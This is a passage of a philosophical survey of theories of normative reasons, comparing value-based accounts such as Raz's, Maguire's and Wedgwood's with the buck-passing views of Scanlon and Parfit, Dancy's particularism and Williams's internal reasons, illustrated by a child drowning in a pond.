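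Reasons do sometimes require an action. At the pond, Raz would say that you ought to wade in because the child's danger is a conclusive reason to. John Broome, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests explaining such verdicts by giving each reason a weight, perhaps a number, and comparing the totals on each side. Raz says he knows of no verdict that we can explain this way, and he finds the idea of such weights hard to understand. He treats "weighing" as a metaphor, as he does his own frequent talk of one reason "defeating" another. On his view, we reach a verdict by reasoning from the reasons and the relations between them.

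This fits the career example well, because numbers would make the two jobs either equal or unequal. It is less satisfying in the pond example, where the obvious explanation of why saving the child outweighs sparing the shoes is that a child's life matters so much more. But Raz can accept that the huge difference in value settles this case without accepting a general formula for turning amounts of value into the weights of reasons.

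### Whether Raz holds a value-based theory

Philosophers often cite Raz as the leading defender of the value-based theory. In *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Heuer (2023) quotes Raz's 2001 remark that "reasons depend exclusively on values". Chang reports that in his 2011 book Raz defends the view that a fact is a reason for an action because it establishes that the action has some value.

Maguire nevertheless calls the attribution "disputable". He thinks that in the essay in *Engaging Reason* Raz was more concerned with motivating reasons than normative ones. He points out that in 2011 Raz denied that any definition of "reason" would help someone puzzled about what reasons are, because the definition would have to use an equally puzzling term. In 2016 Raz also rejected the claim that a reason's weight is proportional to the value of what the action would bring about.

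Chang describes Raz as a "reasons-centrist", someone who explains everything normative in terms of reasons. Raz does say that all normative phenomena are normative because they provide reasons or partly consist of them. He does not think values could play this unifying role, because reasons for belief do not depend on the value of believing. If you counted the blades of grass in a lawn and got 2,345,678, you would have a reason to believe that number was correct, even if there were no value in believing it. He also thinks it makes no sense to ask for the source of normativity as a whole.

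These points are compatible with a value-based account of reasons for *action*. Even if we cannot define "reason" in other terms, value might still explain why a particular fact is a reason. Reasons could also depend on value without their weight being proportional to it. And someone can think that reasons for belief have another basis, as Raz did, while thinking that reasons for action depend on value.

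The nexus makes it harder to say how far Raz fits Kiesewetter's formulation, on which there is a reason to do something if, only if, and because doing it has value. Raz accepts the "only if", but Nate's party shows that he must reject the "if". He can fully accept the "because" if being able to recognise a fact is only an enabling condition, since value can then be the whole ground of the reason. But he also says that facts are reasons *because* rational creatures can recognise and respond to them, which suggests that this capacity is part of the ground. Paakkunainen (2024), in *The normative-explanatory nexus and the nature of reasons*, argues that the nexus should have led Raz to treat reasons as premises of good reasoning instead. Raz is probably best described as holding a value-based view of reasons for action with an extra condition, inside a wider theory that puts reasons first.

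### Scanlon's response

For Raz, the fact that wading in will save the child is a reason to wade in because it makes wading in good. T. M. Scanlon defends a buck-passing account, which reverses this order of explanation. On his account, to be good is to have other properties, such as saving a life, that give us reasons to respond favourably.

In *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, a paper for a conference in tribute to Raz, Scanlon (2023) asks how much he and Raz disagreed. Scanlon had been arguing against the idea that goodness is a single property that comes in amounts and that we have reason to maximize. Raz also denied that we must promote the greatest possible value. When Raz says that there must be some value in an action, Scanlon takes him to mean particular values, such as loyalty, which provide the reasons.

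Scanlon tests this by comparing loyalty with courage. People who act courageously judge correctly whether a risk is worth taking, and their reasons are the considerations for and against taking it, not usually courage itself. But someone who keeps a friend's secret at some risk to herself does act out of loyalty, because her reason depends on his being her friend. Scanlon therefore accepts that a particular value can provide reasons, though he thinks we can analyse that value in terms of reasons too. This brings him closer to Raz, but they still disagree about whether value or reasons come first.

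Raz and Scanlon also both conclude that your own well-being is not usually a reason for you to do anything. Raz thinks well-being consists in success in worthwhile activities and relationships that you pursue for their own value, so a cellist who played only to improve her own life would not be engaging with music in the way that improves a life. Scanlon argues that to call something good for you is just to say that you have reasons of a certain kind to want it, so treating its goodness for you as a further reason would count the same reasons twice. He adds an exception that he thinks Raz could accept. A person with no friends may have reason to look for some because of the difference friendship would make to her life.

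Scanlon admits an exception to the broad claim that facts about what is good are never themselves reasons. The fact that something would be good for a person can be a reason for someone who cares about that person. This gives the child's parents a reason to wade in, but not a stranger who does not care about her. For the stranger, Scanlon can appeal to his theory of what we owe to each other, on which we have strong reason not to do something if others could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. Raz can give the parents and the stranger the same answer, that wading in is good because it will save the child, whoever does it.

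## The value-based theory of reasons in its explicit form

Raz tied reasons for action to value, but he thought no definition of "reason" would help someone puzzled by reasons. Maguire offers a definition. On his account, the fact that an action would promote a state of affairs is a reason for the action if, only if, and because the state of affairs is valuable. Wading into the pond would promote the child's survival, which is valuable, so the fact that it would do so is a reason to wade in. Diving out of a window would promote the breaking of your bones, which is not valuable, so the fact that it would do so is no reason to dive. When the state of affairs is bad, the fact is a reason against the action.

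By "valuable" Maguire means finally valuable, and not just valuable relative to a particular person. The drowning is bad because of the child's suffering and the life she loses, whoever is walking past, and it gives a reason to anyone who can prevent it. Aquinas left it unclear why the child's good should matter to a stranger. Maguire says that on his theory the question whether there are reasons to benefit others never arises, but this is true only because his definition of a reason already includes the answer. Someone who doubts, as Foot did, that anything is good without qualification will not accept that definition.

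Maguire uses "promote" broadly, so that an action can promote a state of affairs by causing it, making it more likely, or being an instance of it. He once saw a paraplegic woman drive her wheelchair down the middle of Broadway, slowing traffic to a crawl. He thought it magnificent, and he says the value of doing such a thing gave her a reason to do it, whatever its effect on the drivers.

The theory leaves open which things are valuable. As Kiesewetter notes, Roger Crisp thinks that every ultimate reason rests on well-being, while Maguire leaves room for love, beauty and ecological diversity. But the theory rules out reasons to pursue worthless ends. Maguire points out that on Finlay's analysis, which makes goodness relative to ends, there is a reason to switch on a doomsday machine, because doing so would serve the end of destroying all sentient life. On Maguire's view, there is no reason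 at all to switch it on.

### Three stages

The definition is the first of three stages, and it sorts facts about what an action would promote into those that are reasons and those that are not. In the second stage, Maguire picks out the basic reasons, which add weight of their own, because one good thing can be described in many ways. If pressing a button would give a dog a treat, then pressing it would make a dog happy, make a sentient creature happy, and make a dog happy on a Tuesday afternoon. Each of these facts is a reason to press the button, but they shouldn't be counted as three separate reasons. Maguire traces them all to one basically valuable state of affairs, such as this dog's being happy to a certain degree for a certain time, a description that includes all and only what matters to the value.

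When you donate to charity, there may not yet be any fact about which people will benefit, so no particular person's happiness can be the basic reason to donate. Maguire therefore allows a basic reason to specify how many people would benefit and by how much, without specifying who they are.

The third stage deals with the other things people call reasons. The fact that the child is drowning is not about what wading in would promote, yet most people would cite it first. According to Maguire, people cite whichever relevant fact their listener is missing. Suppose everyone knows that Frank needs cheering up and that flowers would do it, but they wonder whether he can see well enough to enjoy them. Telling them that his eyesight is good then sounds like giving a reason to bring flowers. Maguire calls such considerations indicating reasons. The fact that the child is drowning points to a basic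 reason, that wading in would save a life, but adds no weight to it. The value of her life adds no weight either, since it is only the condition that makes the fact that wading in would save a life a reason.

### Weight, means and overlap

Maguire's main argument for the theory is that it explains how the weight of reasons varies. The more valuable a state of affairs, the weightier the reason to promote it. The reason is also weightier when the action is more likely to succeed. If holidays in Turkey and Greece would be equally enjoyable, but you have a 75 per cent chance of getting a Turkish visa in time and a 25 per cent chance of a Greek one, you have more reason to apply for the Turkish visa.

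Reasons also pass from ends to means. If there is a reason to give Frank flowers, there is a reason to go to the flower shop, and the second reason is never weightier than the first. Maguire thinks this pattern is too regular to be a coincidence. On his theory, the same value supports both actions, because going to the shop promotes whatever good the flowers would do. The weight of the reason to go also depends on the probability that going will lead to giving the flowers. Since that probability is never greater than one, the extra step can reduce the weight but not increase it.

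Finally, the theory explains why some reasons overlap. Wading in would ruin your shoes, and it would cost you 90 dollars in footwear. These don't count as two separate reasons to stay dry, because they are the same loss.

The pond case shows how the parts fit together. Maguire gives no figures for it, and the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose that the child's survival has a value of 1,000 and the loss of your shoes a value of −1. She has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if you wade in and a 10 per cent chance if you don't, since someone else may come. Wading in is certain to ruin the shoes. If we also assume, as Maguire tentatively does, that probability multiplies value, the weights are:

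- for wading in: (0.9 − 0.1) × 1,000 = 800
- against wading in: 1 × 1 = 1

The 90 dollars adds nothing to the second figure. If a lifeguard has already reached the child and going in would make no difference to her chances, the first figure drops to zero and you have more reason to keep your shoes dry than to wade in. Suppose instead that there is a fence round the pond and you have a 75 per cent chance of getting over it. The reason to climb has a weight of 0.75 × 800 = 600. It is lighter than the reason to wade in, and you should not add the two, because both depend on the same child's life.

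This arithmetic requires us to know how much better the child's life is than the shoes, not only that it is better. With these figures, you would have more reason to spare your shoes if wading in raised her chances by less than one in a thousand, and we can't tell from the theory whether that is the right threshold. Raz's young woman, who could find neither nursing nor music better, might have no such figures. Maguire's definition does not require them, since he asks only that value order states of affairs at least partially. But without figures, his theory determines less about how much reasons weigh.

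The facts about weight, transmission and overlap also give only limited support to value in particular. We should expect them if reasons depend on something that comes in degrees and that actions can promote. Desires come in degrees too, and Maguire accepts that a desire-based theory could explain much the same facts. The choice between value and desire therefore depends on other cases, such as the doomsday machine and Quinn's man who turns on radios. A philosopher who treats reasons as basic can also accept the facts, but would have to build the link between ends and means into the nature of a reason, whereas Maguire derives it.

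### Why value need not be maximised

Maguire rejects two assumptions that would together require everyone to produce as much value as possible: that the weight of a reason is simply value multiplied by probability, and that you always ought to do what you have most reason to do. He thinks what you have most reason to do may go beyond duty. He also thinks your reasons to help friends and family can weigh more than your reasons to help strangers, even though your friends' interests are no more valuable. He suggests that caring about one's friends is more valuable than caring about strangers, and that this increases the weight of the reasons. On this view, you might have more reason to save your own child from the pond than to save two children you don't know.

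Wedgwood (2009), in *Intrinsic Values and Reasons for Action*, avoids maximising in a different way. For him, a reason in favour of an action is an intrinsically good feature of the action. Maguire also allows actions to have final value, as the woman on Broadway shows, but Wedgwood makes the action's own value the source of every reason. That value depends partly on the action's consequences, each of which he compares with a benchmark, perhaps the average of what the serious alternatives would bring about. It also depends on how involved the agent is in bringing each consequence about, because greater involvement magnifies the consequence's goodness or badness. You are more involved in a death if you cause it than if you fail to prevent it, and more so if you intend it than if you merely foresee it.

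Suppose you can either destroy something of great value while Fred, a stranger, fails to stop you, or fail to stop Fred from destroying it. The total outcomes are equally bad, so a consequentialist who judges actions only by their total outcomes would rank the two options equally. Wedgwood can say that you have a reason to prefer the second, because you are less involved in the destruction. He agrees with most consequentialists that value is impartial and that saving five lives is better than saving one. But on his account, someone who follows their reasons aims to act well at that moment rather than to bring about the best possible world.

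Wedgwood sets out this theory without arguing for it at length, and its most doubtful part is the claim that involvement magnifies value. Pushing a child into a pond is plainly worse than failing to pull her out. But it may be worse because you have a stronger reason not to do it, in which case the reason explains the value rather than the reverse. Wedgwood's independent explanation is that the more thought and effort you put into bringing about something bad, the more evil is guiding your will. This may explain why intending a death is worse than foreseeing it, but it does less to explain why causing a death is worse than allowing it when you intend neither.

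### The surprise party

On both theories, there is a reason to do anything that is valuable to do. Nate's surprise party tests this claim, because he would enjoy the party but cannot go in because of it without spoiling the surprise. Maguire could reply that the basic reason is that going in would promote Nate's enjoyment, and Nate can act on that once a friend tells him so. On this reply, the party is only an indicating reason, and it does not matter much if an indicating reason cannot guide him.

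Suppose instead that Nate enjoys only what he does not expect to enjoy. He then cannot go in for the sake of enjoying himself without losing the enjoyment, although going in is still well worth doing. If he has a reason to go in, he can never act on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are such reasons. Much like Raz, Way and Whiting start in *Reasons and Guidance* from the thought that reasons are there to guide us. *Normative reasons and motivational capacities* defends the opposite view, that there are "elusive" reasons, which exist only as long as the agent doesn't know the facts that constitute them. On that view, the party is no objection to the theory. But it is hard to be sure that Nate has a reason, because his friends could say all they need to by saying that it would be good if he went in.

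If there are no elusive reasons, a defender of the theory can adopt a version Heuer describes, on which a reason to act is the fact that an available action has value, provided that the agent can act for that reason. Kiesewetter warns that conditions like this must avoid circularity. This one can do so if "reason" in the added condition means a motivating reason rather than a normative one. The condition is then only that the agent could do the action in light of the fact. What this rules out depends on what "could" means, and *Reasons and Guidance* develops an interpretation of the guidance requirement that avoids the supposed counterexamples.

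A defender of the theory who adds the condition must give up the claim that value is always enough for a reason, but can still hold that value gives reasons their authority, since the condition may only enable value to provide a reason. Promises seem to show that there can be a reason without any prior value, which would be a separate and more serious problem for the theory.

### Reasons for belief

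Maguire limits his theory to things that people choose between or rationally control, such as actions and plans. Value can also bear on beliefs. If believing that you will die alone would make it harder for you to find love, that counts against having the belief. But evidence can give you a reason to believe something even when there is no value in believing it, as Raz's example of the blades of grass shows.

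This matters because many philosophers think evidence counts in favour of a belief in the same sense that the child's danger counts in favour of a rescue. If they are right, counting in favour of something cannot consist in a connection with value. Maguire denies that the relation is the same. He thinks evidence makes a belief fitting, and he argues that considerations of this sort do not have weights that we can add up, so they are not reasons in his sense. That is hard to accept for belief, since two independent witnesses seem to give you more reason to believe something than one does.

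Rowland (2022), in *Value-First Accounts of Reasons and Fit*, describes another way out, defended by Chris Cowie and by Maguire and Jack Woods. On their view, reasons for belief are only "formally" normative. Any rule gives people reasons in this thin sense. If we invent a game in which everyone has to say "hat" whenever someone says "cat", the rules give us a reason to say "hat", but nobody who ignores the game is making a real mistake. Moral reasons are "robustly" normative, because someone who ignores them is making a real mistake. If evidence gives only formal reasons, a theory of robust reasons does not have to explain them. But someone who ignores overwhelming evidence does seem to be making a real mistake, not just breaking the rules of a game.

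Rowland explores a different response, which keeps reasons for belief robust and still explains them by value. Maguire and Wedgwood hold direct theories, which explain a reason to do something by the value of doing it or of what it would bring about. On Rowland's indirect theory, a fact that is a reason according to some standard is a genuine reason if it is better in itself for us to be guided by that standard for its own sake than not to be. Suppose you have excellent evidence that there are six specks of dust on your desk. Believing that there are six has no value. But it may be better in itself to be guided by the standard of believing what the evidence supports, because this involves caring about knowledge and understanding, which are valuable. If so, your evidence is a genuine reason to believe that there are six specks, since it is a reason according to that standard.

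The same move helps with some moral cases. Many people think you have most reason not to push a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, even though his death would save more lives. This judgment is hard to reconcile with a direct theory on which reasons follow the value of outcomes. On Rowland's theory, pushing him might be better, but being guided by a moral code that forbids it is also better in itself, because following that code involves responding properly to people's dignity.

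This resembles rule consequentialism, the view that right actions are those allowed by the rules that would have the best consequences if people accepted them. But Rowland sets aside the consequences of following a standard. Someone who follows a code against informing on others may avoid a beating, but that does not make being guided by the code better in itself. The restriction also helps the theory handle the case of a demon who will punish everyone unless people admire demons. Adopting the demon's standard might protect people, and a person might adopt it out of concern for them, but that concern is not part of being guided by the standard. So it does not follow that demons deserve admiration.

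Kiesewetter doubted that anyone could give a plausible indirect account of all practical reasons. Rowland's proposal is general, but it is open to an old objection to rule consequentialism. If believing that there are six specks of dust is worthless, it isn't clear why the value of a general standard should give you a reason to believe it now. The theory also gives a less natural explanation of the pond case. A direct theorist can say that you have a reason to save the child because her life is valuable. On the indirect theory, her danger gives you a reason because it is valuable to be guided by a standard on which you should save her, and the value of her life helps explain why being guided by that standard is better.

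Rowland, who has defended a buck-passing account elsewhere, is cautious about the indirect theory. It gives up one attraction of starting from value, the idea that we always have most reason to do what is best. It also needs to explain what the different kinds of goodness have in common, which Rowland's own analysis of them in terms of reasons already does. Rowland suspects that even if defenders of the indirect theory could solve both problems, the two views would only be tied.

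## Scanlon, Parfit and Dancy on whether reasons come before value

Maguire and Wedgwood explain reasons in terms of value, whereas T. M. Scanlon, Derek Parfit and Jonathan Dancy start with reasons. All three think that the child's danger counts in favour of wading into the pond, and that we cannot analyse what it is for a fact to count in favour of something. Scanlon and Parfit then explain value in terms of reasons, but Dancy does not.

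### Counting in favour as basic

Parfit (1942–2017), an Oxford philosopher, says in *On What Matters* (2011) that it is hard to explain what a reason is. We can say that a fact gives us a reason when it counts in favour of an action or attitude, but "counts in favour of" means roughly "gives a reason for". He thinks the concept of a reason, like those of time and consciousness, can be explained only by getting people to think thoughts that use it, such as the thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony.

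Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, thinks Parfit gives up too early on analysing reasons. A reason to believe something seems to be evidence that it is true, and we can say a good deal about evidence using probability theory. If we could analyse reasons for belief but not reasons for action, Smith argues, the word "reason" would cover two things with nothing in common, like a single word for numbers and dogs. He takes a more general analysis from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A belief is correct if it is true, trust is correct if the person trusted is trustworthy, and a desire is correct if its object is desirable. A reason for any of these attitudes is evidence that the attitude is correct.

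This works better for belief than for desire. A reliable friend's word that a film is worth seeing is evidence that it is, but doesn't make it worth seeing. The child's suffering is part of what makes saving her desirable, as well as evidence that it is. Parfit could also reply that "evidence" just means "reason to believe", so that even the analysis of reasons for belief uses the concept it was supposed to explain.

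Even if Parfit is right that we cannot analyse the concept of a reason, value might still explain why particular facts are reasons. Scanlon rules this out, because he thinks there is no value prior to reasons that could explain them.

### The pleasant resort

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon uses the example of a pleasant resort. Its pleasantness makes it good and gives you a reason to visit, but its being good does not seem to give you a second reason. Scanlon concludes that reasons are provided by the properties that make something good rather than by its goodness, a view known as the buck-passing account of value. *The Normative and the Evaluative* (Rowland 2018) describes a resort whose sandy beaches and quiet rooms both make it good and give people reasons to want to go there.

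Stratton-Lake (2017), in *The buck passing account of value*, finds two claims in this account. The positive claim is that to be good is to have properties that give us reasons for favourable responses. The negative claim is that goodness itself is never a reason.

Parfit accepts the positive claim but amends the negative one. Suppose one medicine is the safest and most effective, and therefore the best. Parfit thinks that its being the best is a reason to take it, but that this reason gets all its force from the medicine's safety and effectiveness, so it would be odd to count it as a third reason alongside them. Stratton-Lake doubts that this makes sense. If the medicine's being the best has no weight, it does not seem to count in favour of taking it, and if it has some weight, it is hard to see why it adds nothing to the total. He suggests instead that goodness can be a reason for someone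 who does not know what makes the medicine good. Similarly, muddy tyre tracks leading to a garage are a reason to think that someone is at home, but once you have looked through the window and seen the car, they give you no further reason to think so.

Scanlon himself allows an exception. A carpenter chooses a hammer for its balance and smooth handle, and its being a good hammer gives her no further reason to choose it. But for a friend who is buying her a present and has no use for a hammer himself, the fact that it is a good hammer is itself a reason to choose it.

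These exceptions don't undermine Scanlon's main point that a resort's goodness is not an independent reason to be added to its pleasantness. But someone who thinks reasons depend on value can agree with him. For Maguire, value is the condition that makes a fact a reason, and it adds no weight of its own. In a proof, the premises that all whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale together support the conclusion that Moby Dick is a mammal. The entailment explains why they support it, without being a third premise. The value of enjoying yourself might likewise explain why the resort's pleasantness is a reason to go.

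Scanlon says that a reason to see a good play may be that it would provide an entertaining evening. Heuer asks why this does not pass the buck to the play's wit and complex characters. Scanlon answers that those features are reasons to see the play only because they make it entertaining, whereas its being entertaining does not have to make the play good in order to be a reason. So he accepts that one feature can explain why another is a reason. Someone who explains reasons by value will go one step further and say that an evening's being entertaining is a reason because being entertained is worthwhile, and counting the reasons to see the play will not show which view is right.

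Scanlon replies to this in arguing against Donald Regan, who thought that we have reason to care about other people's lives because what happens in them can be impartially good. On Scanlon's account, calling something impartially good only asserts that people have reason to care about it, and doesn't explain why they have that reason. The reply is correct, but it relies on the positive claim, and the resort example directly supports only the negative one.

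Rowland therefore gives separate arguments for the positive claim. The first is that it explains why there are always reasons to favour what is good. A theory on which value grounds reasons also explains this, so the argument does not support putting reasons before value. The second is that the claim explains what a good knife, a good diet and a good state of affairs have in common. This argument is stronger, because someone who takes value as basic still has to explain what these kinds of goodness share.

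### Why Parfit called his view value-based

Parfit's terminology can mislead readers about whether he thinks reasons come before value. *Facts, ends, and normative reasons* quotes a 1997 paper in which he wrote that we have reason to pursue an aim "when, and because, it is relevantly worth achieving", and called this account value-based. This sounds like Kiesewetter's formulation, on which reasons hold because of value.

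In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) contrasts value-based theories with desire-based ones. On a desire-based theory, your reasons to pursue an aim come from your wanting it. On a value-based theory, they come from the facts that give you reason to want it, and you would have those reasons even if you didn't want it. He thinks the deepest disagreement is about our reasons for having aims in the first place. A desire-based theorist cannot say that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whatever else they want.

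Parfit then asks what makes one of two ordeals worse. On a view suggested by Moore, the greater pain of one ordeal makes it worse, and its being worse gives you a reason to prefer the other. On the buck-passing view, for one ordeal to be worse just is for it to have a property, such as being more painful, that gives you a reason to prefer the other. Parfit is inclined to accept the buck-passing view. If it is true, he says, value-based theories need not use the concepts of good, bad or value at all, because calling something good is just a shorter way of saying that it has features that give us reasons to want it.

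So Parfit does not hold a value-based theory in Kiesewetter's sense. For him, the pain gives you the reason, and its badness does not explain why it does. Other writers use the label as broadly as he does. Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, refers to "buckpassing" versions of the value-based view, and Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, defines that view partly by the claim that desires do not provide reasons. A philosopher who says that reasons are value-based may therefore mean only that they do not come from desires.

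### Dancy on favouring and what makes it possible

Dancy argues in *Practical Reality* (2000) that reasons are facts, not mental states. If you wade in because a child is drowning, your reason is that she is drowning, not your belief that she is. Dancy wants the same thing to be able to favour an action and to be the reason someone acts on. This leads him to an unusual view of the passer-by who plunges in after a floating doll, thinking it is a child. Dancy says the man's reason was that a child was drowning, as he supposed, even though no child was. Raz would explain the plunge by the man's belief, so he does not have to say that something that is not the case can explain an action.

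Dancy also denies that desires create reasons. He thinks that people want things for reasons, and that a desire can pass those reasons on to an action but cannot add to them. If there is no reason to want to turn on radios, wanting to turn them on gives you no reason to do it. A critic could reply that a reason for having a desire is different from a reason for acting on it. A whim for the left-hand one of two identical cakes may settle which one to take, even if you had no reason for the whim.

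Besides the conditions that enable a reason, Dancy recognises facts that strengthen one. The fact that nobody else is near the pond strengthens your reason to wade in, but is not itself a reason to do so. He concludes that a feature that favours an action in one context may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the action. A resort's pleasantness is normally a reason to visit, but if the guests enjoy themselves by watching staff suffer, many people would say that their enjoyment is no reason to go. Someone who thinks reasons depend on value can explain this by saying that such pleasure is worthless. Dancy can say that the cruelty disables the reason, though one can then ask why cruelty has this effect.

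In *Practical Shape* (2018), Dancy applies this picture to reasoning. He argues, as Aristotle did, that we can reason directly to an action and not only to a belief about what to do. If you reason well at the pond, you respond to the considerations by doing what they most favour, which is to wade in.

It is less clear whether Dancy thinks that value explains why a consideration favours an action. Rowland tentatively places him among those who hold that neither reasons nor value reduces to the other, but this leaves the question open, because value could explain reasons even if reasons do not reduce to it. Dancy also rejects buck-passing, so he does not share Scanlon's ground for denying that value could explain reasons. However, he cannot think that value explains *every* reason to act, because he thinks that a promise to tie one shoelace before the other gives you a reason to do something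 of no prior value. At most, he could accept the explanation in cases like the pond.

Rowland objects that if neither reasons nor value comes first, it is a mystery why they match so closely. The objection is somewhat weaker if, as Dancy thinks, they do not always match.

### Reasons belong to someone

In *Should we pass the buck?*, Dancy (2006) objects to Scanlon's account on the ground that a reason is always a reason for some person to do or feel something, whereas a thing can be good without anyone having such a reason. Rowland gives the example of a bird feeling pleasure in a world without rational beings. The bird's pleasure is good, but nobody there has a reason to welcome it, so Scanlon's account seems to imply that it is not good.

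Rowland replies that *we* have a reason to be glad of the bird's pleasure, although the bird lives in a merely possible world. If that fails, a buck-passer can say that a thing is good when anyone who was there would have reason to favour it. This revision has a problem if the absence of people is part of what is good, as when birds flourish on a planet that nobody will ever disturb. If someone were there to favour that situation, it would no longer exist. Rowland's first reply avoids this problem, since people can favour a situation they only imagine. Even so, the pleasure seems to be good because of what it is like for the bird, and our reasons to be glad of it seem to depend on its being good.

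In *Buck-Passing and the Consequentialism/Deontology Distinction*, Olson attributes another objection to Dancy, that buck-passing threatens to settle a moral debate too early. Some deontologists think you can have a reason to do something even though doing it is not good. If being good just is having properties that provide reasons for favourable responses, and acting is one of those responses, these deontologists are wrong by definition. Olson thinks the objection is well founded, though not in exactly the sense Dancy intended. Stratton-Lake thinks the analysis of goodness should mention only reasons for attitudes, not reasons for action, which would limit the problem. A reason to tie a shoelace would then not automatically make tying it good.

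Gregory (2013) raises a different objection. He thinks facts about reasons presuppose facts about goodness, because reasons can themselves be good or bad. A buck-passer can answer that "good reason" just means "weighty reason". Gregory proposes to reduce reasons to the value of motives, so that the child's danger would be a reason to wade in because it is good to be moved by that danger.

### The demon who wants admiration

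Suppose a demon will torture you unless you admire him for his own sake. You seem to have an excellent reason to admire him. If being good is having properties that give us reasons for favourable attitudes, it follows that the demon is good, but he plainly isn't. Philosophers say that the threat is the wrong kind of reason to make the demon good, and the buck-passer has to explain what makes it the wrong kind without appealing to goodness.

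Parfit answers by distinguishing between reasons that come from the object of an attitude and reasons that come from the effects of having it. The demon's courage, if he had any, would be an object-given reason to admire him. His threat is a reason only because admiring him would protect you. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen replied that this distinction is only approximate. That the demon will torture people who don't admire him is also a fact about him, so we still need to know which facts about an object count, and it would be circular to answer "those that make it good".

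Scanlon tries to pick out the right facts by looking at what people want from things of the relevant kind. If the demon threatened to torture anyone who did not buy hammers from his firm, you would have reason to buy one, but that would not make his hammers good. People want hammers for driving nails, and the threat does not make his hammers any better at that. This is convincing about hammers, but Scanlon admits that it is less clear whether the approach works for other kinds of goodness, where the relevant interests are harder to specify.

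Rowland denies that the threat is a reason to admire the demon for his own sake. On the usual version of this reply, it is a reason to *want* to admire him, and to take a pill that would make you do so. If someone offers you a million pounds to believe that the number of stars is even, you likewise have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but no reason to think that it is even. This explains why people cannot normally come to admire someone in response to a threat. The reply will not persuade those who think that anything that counts in favour of having an attitude is a reason for it.

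Some philosophers conclude that we should define goodness in terms of fitting attitudes. If a demon makes it useful to admire him, admiring him is still not fitting. The example is also a problem for anyone who grounds reasons for *attitudes* in the value of having them, since admiring the demon would be very valuable.

Action raises no parallel puzzle. If the demon will torture you unless you wade into an empty pond, you have a reason to wade in. What an action would achieve can count in its favour, whereas what admiring someone would achieve has no bearing on whether they are admirable. This suggests that value might explain reasons for action even if it does not explain reasons for attitudes.

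### Combining the two accounts

That leaves room for a view on which value explains reasons for action while reasons for attitudes explain value. At the pond, the explanation would go as follows:

1. Facts about the child's life, such as what she would experience and do, give everyone reason to want her to live.
2. Her survival is good because there are these reasons to want it.
3. Wading in would save her, and because her survival is good, this is a reason to wade in.

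This is not circular, because reasons to want the child to survive explain why the child's survival is good, and that goodness then explains a reason to act. It would be circular if we defined that goodness partly by reasons to bring the survival about, so the combination needs Stratton-Lake's restriction to attitudes. The combination also gives a stranger a reason to act, since everyone has reason to want the child to live.

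Smith defends something close to the last step. He argues that reasons for action reduce to the desirability of acting, even where nobody could act on the relevant desire. For example, it might be amusing, and therefore desirable, for you to squawk spontaneously like a chicken, but you can't do so spontaneously if you set out to do it. Raz would deny that you have any reason to squawk. Anyone who accepts the combined view can side with Raz by adding the condition that you must be able to act for the reason, or with Smith by leaving that condition out.

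It is harder to say why the explanation should appeal to value at all. Parfit thinks that when an aim is worth achieving, the same facts give us reason both to have the aim and to try to achieve it. If so, the facts about the child's life could give you reason both to want her to live and to wade in, without any appeal to the goodness of her survival. The defender can reply that Maguire's account of means, probabilities and overlapping reasons needs something that actions can promote to different degrees. But the strength of our reasons to want each outcome could probably serve that purpose too.

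On the combined view, reasons to act get their authority from the good, but the good gets its authority from reasons to want things. Aquinas would reject the second claim, since he held that a thing's perfection makes it desirable. Someone who accepts the combined view can agree with Maguire about why the child's drowning is a reason to wade in, and with Scanlon about what it is for the child's survival to be good.

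## Reasons as what an ideal or well-reasoning agent would act on

For Scanlon and Parfit, the child's danger counts in favour of wading into the pond, and nothing more basic explains why. Other philosophers explain it in terms of good reasoning. Some say the danger is a reason for you because you would want to wade in if you deliberated well. Others say it is a reason because you could reason well from it to wading in.

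### Williams on internal reasons

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams distinguished two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if the action would serve some motive the person has, while on the external reading it can be true whatever the person's motives. Williams argued that such claims are true only on the internal reading.

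The simplest internal theory is that people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires. Williams thought this too simple. He imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain what he does just as they would if the bottle held gin. Williams preferred to say that the man only thinks he has a reason to drink it. A desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong that acting would satisfy it. People can also have reasons they don't know about, because they don't know some fact that is closely relevant to what they want.

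For Williams, deliberation includes finding the easiest way to get what you want, but also fitting several aims into one day, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more to you, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. It can change your desires, since imagining an outcome more vividly may make you want it or stop wanting it. Deliberation starts from what Williams called the agent's "subjective motivational set", which contains loyalties, emotional habits, values and long-term projects as well as desires, and many of these are unselfish. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from this set could motivate him to do it.

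Suppose a man is walking past the pond, worrying about his shoes. On Williams's view, he has a reason to wade in if picturing the child's terror would make him want to help, even if he never pictures it. But if nothing he cares about would lead him to want to help, however well he deliberated, he has no reason to wade in. We could still call him cruel or selfish, and say that it would be better if he helped. Williams thought that telling such a man he has a reason amounts to accusing him of irrationality, and that this accusation is "bluff". On his view, an action can be well worth doing even though the person who could do it has no reason to.

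Williams argued for this with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose the family claim that he has a reason to enlist whatever he wants. Williams's argument against them runs roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason, someone could act for it, and it would then help explain the action.
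2. The family's claim is supposed to be true even if Owen has no motive to enlist, so its truth alone could not explain his enlisting. His coming to believe it could.
3. If he came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would have a motive, and an internal claim would now be true of him.
4. So if he had an external reason all along, he must be able to acquire the belief and the motive by deliberating correctly, and not just because his family's rhetoric swept him away.
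5. But deliberation has to start from some motive. If Owen could reach the new motive by deliberating from his old ones, his reason was internal from the start. If he couldn't, he had nothing to deliberate from.

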